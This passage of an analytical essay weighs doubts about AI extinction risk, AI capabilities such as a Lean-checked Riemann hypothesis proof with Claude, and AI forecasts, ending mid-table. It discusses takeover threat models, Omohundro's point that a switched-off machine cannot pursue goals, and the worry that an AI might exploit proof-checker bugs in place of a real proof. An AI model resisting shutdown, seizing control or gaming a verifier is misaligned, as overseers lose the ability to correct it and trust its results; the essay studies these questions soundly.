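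Other philosophers think unread evidence undermines a belief less. Fantl argues that a person's total evidence can outweigh an objection they can't fault. Someone who sees a trick proof that 2 = 1 should keep believing that 2 does not equal 1, even if they never spot the division by zero. Goldberg, in *Unpossessed evidence revisited*, argues that philosophers have read too much into some famous thought experiments by Gilbert Harman. The thought experiments illustrate how unseen evidence can stop a belief from counting as knowledge, but Harman wouldn't have agreed that it makes the belief unjustified.

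Fantl has also defended amateurs who hold firm against an argument they can't answer, because a bad argument may look good to someone who doesn't know the field. Ballantyne (2024), in *Introduction to a Symposium on The Limitations of the Open Mind*, says that this defence fails if amateurs reflect on their intellectual situation. On AI risk, Ballantyne seems to have the better case, because nobody has evidence about how a machine that doesn't exist yet would behave that is nearly as strong as everyone's evidence that 2 isn't equal to 1.

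By Milburn's test, a critic who hasn't read the case for the theory can't take its falsehood for granted, since Bostrom, Carlsmith and Hinton are respectable inquirers. The critic can still think the theory is very probably false. The same test applies to a defender who takes the theory's truth for granted without reading Thorstad and Gallow, who are also respectable inquirers.

Suppose a critic who hasn't studied the theory puts the risk at 0.1% but admits a one-in-ten chance that careful study would bring them to 5%. Those estimates are inconsistent, because the cases in which they end up at 5% contribute 10% × 5%, or 0.5%, which is five times their stated estimate. They must either raise that estimate or say that study is much less likely to move them that far. A critic who worries about falling for clever arguments can count only the cases in which study would persuade them for good reasons.

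A critic has some evidence that studying the theory wouldn't change their mind, because the sceptical forecasters still put the risk very low after weeks of study. But a critic who cites those forecasters should also mention that the concerned specialists in the same exercise stayed worried.

### Arguments from motive

Ballantyne's tobacco exception would apply to AI risk if AI companies had produced the case for that risk to serve their own interests. Ball claims roughly this when he says the AI industry has imposed the extinction story on everyone else. He is dismayed that so few reporters looked into where Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings came from, and that most assumed the people who make the technology must know best. He says Silicon Valley has spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men whose creations nobody else can understand. Attributing the danger to their special genius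 flatters them. Ball doesn't accuse them of lying, because they "now seem to believe this myth themselves".

His own examples make it hard to believe that the industry started the story. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. He also mentions the physicist Stephen Hawking's warnings and Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely. The industry may still have spread the story and profited from it.

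In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) answers cruder accusations, such as that companies talk about extinction to advertise their products, distract people from present harms, or get regulations that shut out competitors. He argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. Over half of the researchers in the 2024 AI Impacts survey, most of them academics, gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, began campaigning about the danger in 2023. Others risked a lot of money to speak, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who could have lost $2 million by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024.

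Alexander also points out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had no job in the technology industry in October 2013, when he took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky and others about superintelligence destroying humanity. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he was already worried that developers would race each other and neglect safety.

This is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent the fear to sell Anthropic's products. Alexander's evidence about outsiders is weaker. The survey shows that many academics are worried, but he needs a comparison with company staff to show that they are equally worried. Field's small survey slightly supports him, since people in industry were a little more likely than academics to call the risks overstated. Some of the people he presents as independent are also less independent than they sound. Hinton worked at Google until 2023, and Christiano,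 whom Alexander lists among those who left OpenAI, had joined its board the month before. Ball's complaint about who frames the debate also still holds, since people can frame a debate to their own advantage while believing what they say.

Motive matters most when a listener has to take someone's word. A listener who can't check Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is trusting his honesty and judgement. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning is not evidence of danger. A warning that costs the speaker money, as Coxon's probably did, is better evidence. But the sacrifice mainly shows that the speaker believes the warning, which could still be wrong.

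A listener can judge an argument without trusting the speaker. Omohundro's observation that a machine can't play chess while switched off is just as true in a company's brochure as in a philosophy journal. If Gallow and Thorstad are right that the step from that observation to a takeover fails, their reasons hold no matter who profits from the conclusion. The same goes for reassuring arguments. Running an AI company worth $3 billion doesn't make LeCun wrong to be unworried about extinction.

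Motive becomes relevant again when an argument relies on something outsiders can't check, such as the results of a company's internal tests. The theory's main texts mostly don't rely on claims like that, and AI companies didn't produce these texts. A critic would need evidence about Bostrom and Carlsmith in particular to justify not reading them because of their motives.

### A rule of thumb

A person may decline to study the theory if they have reason to expect it would waste their time. For someone with other things to do, a resemblance to cults can be reason enough, and so can their own history of being too easily persuaded. They can then say that they haven't studied the theory and don't believe it. To say that it is false, they need to either have an objection that would stand whatever the unread books contain or have read the best case for the premise they reject. People with more responsibility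 for the outcome have less excuse for not looking. A legislator voting on rules for AI development should at least ask an adviser to read both sides.

Under this rule, an essay about who frames the debate doesn't have to assess the theory. But a headline like Ball's, "We're all going to die, but not from AI", states that the theory's conclusion is false, and only an argument about the theory could support that. Bender and her co-authors can leave the theory's defenders off their reading list, but they need to have looked for evidence of doom before calling it "nonexistent". Defenders of the theory also need to have read Thorstad before saying that the sceptics have no arguments.

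## How to judge a doubt about what AI systems can do

Not studying a theory about future machines is easier to excuse than not looking at the machines that exist. People can check a capability claim now, so anyone who doubts one has to name a fault in the evidence for it. Someone who says "a chatbot can't really do mathematics" hasn't done that, while someone who says the answers were in the chatbot's training data has named a fault that other people can check.

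### What each kind of evidence settles

Good evidence about a capability rules out other explanations for a system's success, such as luck, cheating or human help. The main kinds of evidence, roughly from strongest to weakest, are computer-checked results, controlled trials, held-out benchmarks, performance in use, and demonstrations.

The strongest kind of evidence is mostly found in mathematics. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, because there are so many steps. Lean is a language for writing such proofs. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust whoever wrote it, whether that was a professor, an AI or a company that wants investors.

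But this settles only the exact statement in the code, which may not be the one people have in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and is false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The two-line version fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Such mismatches also occur in real work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. In about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did.

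A controlled trial assigns people or tasks at random to work with or without AI. It can show that the AI caused a difference for those people, on those tasks, with the version they used. But trials are slow, and companies have often replaced that version by the time the results appear.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and it is held out if the developer has kept the questions out of the system's training data. A held-out benchmark establishes how often the system gets questions of that sort right. If the questions have leaked into the training data, which researchers call contamination, a high score may only reflect memorization. Even without contamination, a score is weak evidence of how well the system would do on tasks that have no known answers.

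Records of how AI systems perform in actual use come closer to what an employer wants to know. But users choose which tasks to give the AI and often help with them, so it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to the AI.

A demonstration, unless faked, shows that a system did something at least once. It doesn't show how often the system fails, because a company can try a hundred times and film the one success. One success is enough for some purposes, such as proving a theorem or breaking into a house. A screenshot of a silly mistake shows only that the system sometimes makes such mistakes.

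This order is only a guide, because a careful benchmark can easily be better evidence than a badly run trial.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood ones. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no ordinary paper. Doubt was a sensible first reaction, because people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year and almost all are wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

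It took about a day to remove that doubt. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after four checks. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, so nobody could have substituted an easier one. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly the one in Mathlib. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof.

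A doubter could still suspect the programs that check the proof. Every Lean proof has to pass a small program called the kernel, and in 2026 people using AI found several bugs in it. Some wondered whether an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has never seen an AI agent try this unless someone asked it to. He had also just written a checker, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's code. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately compiled all 175,187 files and found that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms. The theorem is proved, and anyone who still doubts it has to believe that all these programs have bugs that let through the same false proof.

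Mathematicians don't yet understand the proof, which is a different complaint. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide for human readers still leaves thirteen steps to the Lean code. This lack of understanding is a reason to keep working on the proof, but it doesn't make the theorem less certain.

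One open question is how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but thinks current AI could not have found the proof on its own. Alpöge's account, reproduced in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), partly supports this. Alpöge chose the approach, which combined two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, but he writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

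An earlier attempt also gives Marcus some support. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a member of staff had asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis, and that Claude had failed. It did improve a related result, raising the proven share of zeros on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. But the August attempt is a poor comparison, because Claude may have improved by November and Alpöge's timeline begins with a new result that OpenAI announced only on 6 October. A single success by a mathematician and an AI working together also can't show what either would have managed alone. A better test would give the same model the same starting material with no mathematician, or with a different one.

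The cost is also unknown. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) complains that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much computing power he used. Heavy use of AI can be expensive. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. Cost affects who can repeat a feat and how often, which matters a great deal to a university department, but it doesn't affect whether the feat happened.

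The hardest question is how far the skill extends. Marcus argues that Alpöge and Claude relied on Lean, which checks whether each step is valid, and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. The result reminds him of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but didn't lead to much else. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, also allows that AI might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI.

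Marcus and Yudkowsky agree that AI does best where someone can check the answer. They disagree about how much important work is like that, and another theorem wouldn't settle the disagreement. The comparison with Deep Blue is only partly fair, since IBM built Deep Blue for chess and it could do nothing else, whereas people also use Claude to write software and answer everyday questions. How well Claude does those tasks is an open question that only testing it on them can answer.

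### How quickly doubts go out of date

After Claude's failed attempt in August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That was a fair correction of an overexcited reading of Anthropic's news, but the proof appeared about three months later. Mowshowitz reports that just before then, the forecasting site Metaculus still predicted a solution in about 2035, though he adds that many of its users hadn't updated their estimates. Complaints about the proof's size were out of date within five days, by which time Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, had cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to about 76,000. Rubinstein's checks confirmed that version too.

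A benchmark shows the same thing over a longer period. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) collected difficult questions from experts in many subjects, and the best score in the paper was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% on the same benchmark, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Anthropic's model used tools, while the models in the original paper had none. Phan and colleagues had also removed questions that leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were bound to be low. A doubter could add that most of the questions are public and might have appeared in training data or web search results. These points are all reasonable, and together they may explain a fair part of the rise. But anyone who cited the 8% in early 2025 as proof that AI lacked expert knowledge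 now needs a different argument.

A doubt about a capability should therefore name the system and the date, as in "GPT-4 couldn't do this in 2023." Newer systems don't make that claim false, but "AI can't do this" may be false by the time somebody reads it. "AI will never do this" is a forecast, and no present failure can prove it.

### The AI effect

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is usually credited with the joke that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. After Deep Blue won in 1997, many people who had thought that top-level chess took deep intelligence decided that it took only fast calculation.

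Deep Blue won at chess by searching through enormous numbers of positions, so people learned that chess was a worse test of general intelligence than they had thought. It was reasonable to stop using the test, even though someone had once proposed it.

A person can legitimately revise a test for a reason that would apply just as well if the machine had failed. A wrong answer key, for example, is wrong whoever sits the exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* now has a refined set of 1,000 questions, which is a fair revision as long as questions were dropped because they were faulty and not because models had answered them. Scores on the refined set can still be high. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, reported in October 2026 that Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 68% on it.

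A doubt also deserves more weight if the doubter stated it before the result. Marcus says he predicted in 2024 that AI would gain more from verification methods in mathematics than in other fields. If he did, his complaint about narrowness isn't an excuse he made up after the Riemann proof. Phan and colleagues likewise wrote in their original paper that a high score wouldn't by itself show that AI could do research independently. Someone who said in 2025 that real mathematics required proving something new, and who now says it requires understanding the proof, should at least admit that AI passed the first test. Alexander criticizes Pinker on similar grounds, saying he underrated one generation of models after another.

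### Doubts that held up

Some specific doubts have held up when checked against the evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks from its staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the results.

| Task | Finished without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
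| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Someone who doubted in October that agents could replace researchers for an afternoon was right more often than not, even at the company with perhaps the most to gain from proving them wrong. The agents were also very uneven, succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Programmers can test code, so the 25% figure is evidence against a simple version of the view that AI does well wherever people can test the answer.

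These records of use are imperfect evidence, partly because OpenAI estimated both the success rates and how long a person would take. Its researchers may also be giving agents harder tasks as they come to trust them, in which case the true improvement is larger than the table suggests. In a September post in the same series, OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up less than such measures suggest, because it has many other bottlenecks. Still, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents finished doubled in seven months, so this doubt may not last long.

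Chatbots also make mistakes on questions far easier than those in number theory. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reports on a study of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, about 14% of their answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, ranging from about one in ten for ChatGPT to one in three for Claude. About 6% of answers contained an error that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

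Anthropic responded with a specific doubt, pointing out that part of the test had used the interface for software developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit behind the study says it got comparable results on the ordinary website, which mostly answers that doubt.

Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the same autumn that it gave voters wrong dates. Both results bear on what AI "can" do, but the two tasks require different levels of reliability. An AI can fail many times at a proof and still succeed, because the proof checker Lean rejects failed attempts, whereas a voter asks once, has no checker, and needs the first answer to be right. A critic is therefore justified in saying that AI isn't reliable enough to advise voters, but not in concluding that it can't do anything difficult.

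The doubters' best-known success came from a controlled trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) followed 16 experienced programmers through 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer with it. The trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of how much AI helps them, including favourable ones from 2026.

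However, the first trial is out of date as evidence about programmers' speed today. METR began a second trial later in 2025 and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers who returned from the first trial were now about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits were about 4% faster. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect. Both estimates are also probably too low, because many programmers had started holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. By then it was also hard to recruit people for the half of the experiment that required working without AI.

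### Telling a specific doubt from a refusal to look

A doubt is specific when the doubter names the system, the task and the fault, and can say what result would remove the doubt. The table gives each of four common doubts in two forms, only one of which somebody could investigate.

| Doubt | Specific version | What could answer it | Refusal to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated test data | "The questions were online before training began." | A score on new or private questions | "It must have memorised the answers." |
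| Human help | "A mathematician chose the approach." | The same model's results with nobody guiding it | "People always do the real work." |
| Cost | "Nobody has said how much computing it took." | A published figure, or a repeat on a fixed budget | "Anyone could do it with enough money." |
| Narrowness | "It works where a computer can check each step." | Tests in fields without such checks | "That isn't real intelligence." |

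The remarks in the last column can become good objections if the speaker is willing to test them. Someone who suspects memorisation, for example, can ask whether the model also does well on questions written last week. If it does, they should drop that doubt, though they may still have others.

Enthusiasts can fail the same test. Many of them answer each reported mistake by saying that the tester should have used a newer model. Sometimes they are right, but they have to run the newer model on the same task and report the result.

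## How to judge a doubt about a forecast

Someone who doubts what AI can do now can check by running the newest model, but nobody can check a claim about 2030 that way. A forecaster has to infer what will happen from present evidence, and a doubter can accept all the evidence and still object to the inference.

### What goes into a dated forecast

To predict an AI catastrophe by a certain year, a forecaster needs evidence of what present systems can do, a trend showing how fast they improve, and a theory of how systems much more capable than these would behave. A doubter may accept the evidence but expect the trend to slow. Another may expect very powerful AI soon but deny that it would try to take control. Someone who accepts the whole theory may think very powerful AI is still fifty years away.

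The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025, publishes its reasoning about the trend. Its main evidence used to be a measurement by METR, the organisation that ran the trials with programmers. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of programming task the AI can finish at a given success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The horizon at 80% success reached three hours in April 2026, which most forecasters had not expected until the end of the year (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

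*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses the trend to predict when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. That spring, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had come to think the horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also decided an AI would need a horizon of one year instead of three, because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him.

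By a rough calculation, those two judgements can move the forecast date by almost two years, even when the starting AI is the same. Suppose the AI has a horizon of three hours and a working year is 2,000 hours. Reaching a horizon of three working years takes about 11 doublings, or five years at 5.5 months each. Reaching one working year takes about 9.4 doublings, or a little over three years at 4 months each. The group's own model is more complicated and allows the doublings to speed up.

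Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that it is unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, which can lead to vastly different predictions. For these reasons, they now also use estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers, and AI companies' revenue. Anyone who disputes one of these choices has a specific doubt about the date. That doubt doesn't extend to the theory, because time horizons and revenue aren't evidence about what an AI would want or whether people could stop it.

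### Recalculating Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 0.051 (0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95). Anyone who disagrees with one figure can replace it and multiply again to see how much that doubt changes the result.

| Change to Carlsmith's figures | Risk by 2070 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Such AI is certain to be feasible (65% becomes 100%) | 7.9% |
| Such AI is unlikely to be feasible (65% becomes 20%) | 1.6% |
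| Alignment is probably not much harder (40% becomes 10%) | 1.3% |
| Such AI is certain to be feasible, but alignment is probably not much harder | 2.0% |

Even complete certainty that people can build such AI would raise Carlsmith's estimate by only about half. It would answer a critic whose sole objection was that nobody could build it. But a critic who thinks alignment will be fairly easy could accept that people can build it and still put the risk at 2%, well below Carlsmith's original estimate. AI's achievements so far don't make the first premise certain, either, since a mathematical proof meets only part of what that premise requires.

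The table changes one or two figures and holds the rest fixed, which may be a mistake. Carlsmith warns that people who assign probabilities step by step struggle to imagine learning that the earlier steps are true, so they treat the premises as more independent than they are. His 40% for the difficulty of alignment partly reflects his view that "50 years is a long time to make progress". If very capable AI arrives in 2028, researchers won't have had 50 years. Someone who therefore raises that premise to 60%, and treats feasibility as certain, gets an overall estimate of 11.9%.

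New evidence could also lower the probability of a later premise. Carlsmith expects a good number of smaller failures before a really damaging one, and gives some weight to people learning from them. If early incidents frightened governments into acting, and the probability of trillion-dollar damage fell from 65% to 40%, the risk would be 4.9% even if feasibility were certain, slightly less than the original estimate.

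Carlsmith also checked whether his result depended on the number of steps. He rewrote the argument with three premises instead of six, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

### Scoring forecasters

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the square of the difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and one that was certain but wrong scores 1. Someone who says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a person believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, their expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is lowest when *p* equals *q*.

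The best-known test of this kind in the field is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-range questions. They forecast the year in which an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups also underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests.

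| Outcome | Superforecasters | Brier score | Experts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic subjects) | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25% | 0.56 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |

The Brier scores here treat each line as a yes-or-no question, which suits the medal forecast better than the test-score forecasts. They average 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts, both much worse than a coin flip. One bad score proves little, since a person who gives 2.3% to a hundred unrelated events should expect two or three of them to happen. Four misses in the same direction are more worrying, but it would be unfair to count them as four separate failures, since all four probably came from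 underestimating how fast AI would improve.

The superforecasters did better on green technology, though both groups were too optimistic. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Across the 38 questions that now have answers, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

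### Why good capability forecasts don't validate extinction forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions, such as the one about the Olympiad, with their estimates of long-run risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. With 38 questions, the study could have missed a modest relationship, but the data don't support either side's claim to be the better judges.

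There is also reason to expect a weak relationship, because the medal question was about how fast AI would improve, while an extinction forecast also depends on what goals a very capable AI would have and whether people could correct it. After weeks of debate with worried specialists, the sceptical forecasters still put the risk at 0.12%. If they had given very capable AI only a one-in-five chance of arriving and now regarded it as certain, their estimate should rise fivefold, to 0.6%. That is still far below the specialists' 20%, so most of the gap must come from something other than doubt that such AI will arrive.

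The reason for a forecaster's low estimate of the risk therefore matters. Someone who expected no disaster because progress would be slow has lost their main reason and should say what replaces it. If they instead agree with Thorstad that power can be useful without being worth seizing, their reason still stands, even if they also failed to predict the medal.

Later events won't settle the extinction forecasts directly, since even survival to 2100 would favour the sceptics over the specialists by a factor of only 0.9988/0.80, or 1.25. Argument hasn't settled them either. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's participants had incentives to share their best arguments over four months, but that neither side materially moved the other.

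The next group of questions will be resolved in 2030. One, also mostly about the speed of AI progress, is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts that were too slow and too fast

Recent forecasts have more often put AI progress too late. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In a December 2024 survey, the median date was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd, who had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, gave this sort of breakthrough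 only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

Researchers' dates also depend on how the question is framed. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how likely machines were to beat people at every task within 10, 20 or 50 years, and asked others how many years it would take to reach a given probability of that. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, and the second group's implied the same chance within 17. Anyone who cites a survey date as what experts believe should allow for an error of at least 17 years.

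Forecasters have also expected too much too soon. Todd finds that leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and suggests that a listener who heard "six months" should have expected 6 to 18 months. *AI 2027* forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was forecast. *AI 2027* also overestimated how quickly AI would speed up AI research during 2025.

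In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own scenario and concluded in February 2026 that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. Counting every prediction equally would have given a more favorable average of 75% in February, but they preferred a method that gave the lower figure. Revenue, however, exceeded the forecast. According to Todd, the scenario's leading company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

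Doubters who expected little effect on the wider economy have been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. A person could have badly underestimated how good AI would become at mathematics and still been right about jobs.

### *AI 2027* and its revisions

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Many readers took this as the authors' median forecast, the date by which the authors thought it had an even chance of happening. Todd says it was closer to a modal forecast, the single most likely date. The two can differ a lot. If someone gives 2027 a probability of 25%, and no other year more than 10%, 2027 is their most likely year, but they still think the event will probably come later or never.

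The authors' dates have moved in both directions since.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of programming is 2029, and Lifland's is the early 2030s |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for automated programming moves to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 |

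They count AI researchers as superhuman roughly from the point at which a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human team without AI. The November post, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

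Their biggest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer that progress is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI, which would put events five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

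In August, their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a figure that high by November. If METR is right, their Brier score on that question was at least 0.92, about as bad as the superforecasters' score on the Olympiad. They acknowledge the surprise and discuss what might have gone wrong with their model, but reach no firm conclusion. But the figure itself may be wrong instead, since the model gave it such a low chance and it is a rough estimate about a single company.

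The new forecast is also less certain than its headline suggests. The same post gives dates from February 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher, depending on the method. The methods aren't independent, because several start from METR's estimate or from Anthropic's reports about its own work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people shortening their forecasts after reading METR's report. One of them, Christiano, now thinks AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Treating each person's revised forecast as separate evidence would count the same report several times.

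Critics could correctly say that people who change their dates this often don't know the date, and the authors more or less say so themselves. Keeping to one date while the evidence changed would have been worse. A reader can fairly treat 2027 as a serious possibility and expect the authors to revise it again.

### Marcus on extinction by 2030

Coxon told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that humanity might be gone in five years. Two days after Coxon's original posts, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that scenario, in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. The full title adds "by 2030", so Marcus is mainly doubting the date. He writes that it is not yet true that machines are superintelligent, "though presumably true eventually", and he doesn't believe that they are trying to take over now or will be soon. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About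 AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes another essay in which he disagrees with Coxon "around timing" but finds Coxon's account of the companies plausible.

Marcus and the people he answers may disagree less than the title suggests. Someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 5% also expects it not to happen. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers the next decade, so most of that risk could fall after 2030. A reader would have to compare probabilities for the same period to tell how far apart they are.

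Josh Marshall, who wrote the Talking Points Memo piece, rejects that exercise because, he says, people are putting numbers on things they have no framework for. He is right that nobody can calculate a frequency of extinctions by AI. But Carlsmith observes that people's actions often amount to bets about the future even when they make no explicit forecast. A government that leaves AI alone is acting as if the risk were low, and we can ask it why. Carlsmith also says that his own premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, so he and Marshall may agree that the second digit of a probability estimate deserves little weight.

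Another of Marcus's objections would be just as strong in 2090. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent and wanted control, someone would still have to explain how this leads to "the complete annihilation of the human species". He finds the explanation in Yudkowsky and Soares's book weak, and says that the people who make such warnings know very little about war.

The better chess player nearly always has a way to win, so anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. A defender might apply the same reasoning to a superintelligence, but Marcus questions whether it would have a way to kill eight billion people spread over the whole planet. His objection is strong against the claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone would die. It is weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which doesn't require everyone to die.

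Marcus's record on capabilities is mixed. When Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that AI would make rapid advances in mathematics, Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Schmidt was right. Schmidt also once answered the extinction scenario by saying that people would notice and turn the computers off, and his correct forecast about mathematics doesn't make that a good argument. Likewise, Marcus's mistake about mathematics doesn't invalidate his question about war.

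### What would count against the theory

The institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work separates its theory of AI risk from its forecast of when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. Bensinger and colleagues say that if people develop such AI this decade, the result will be an unprecedented catastrophe. They also say they would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. Different outcomes would count against each claim.

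| Outcome | What it would count against |
|---|---|
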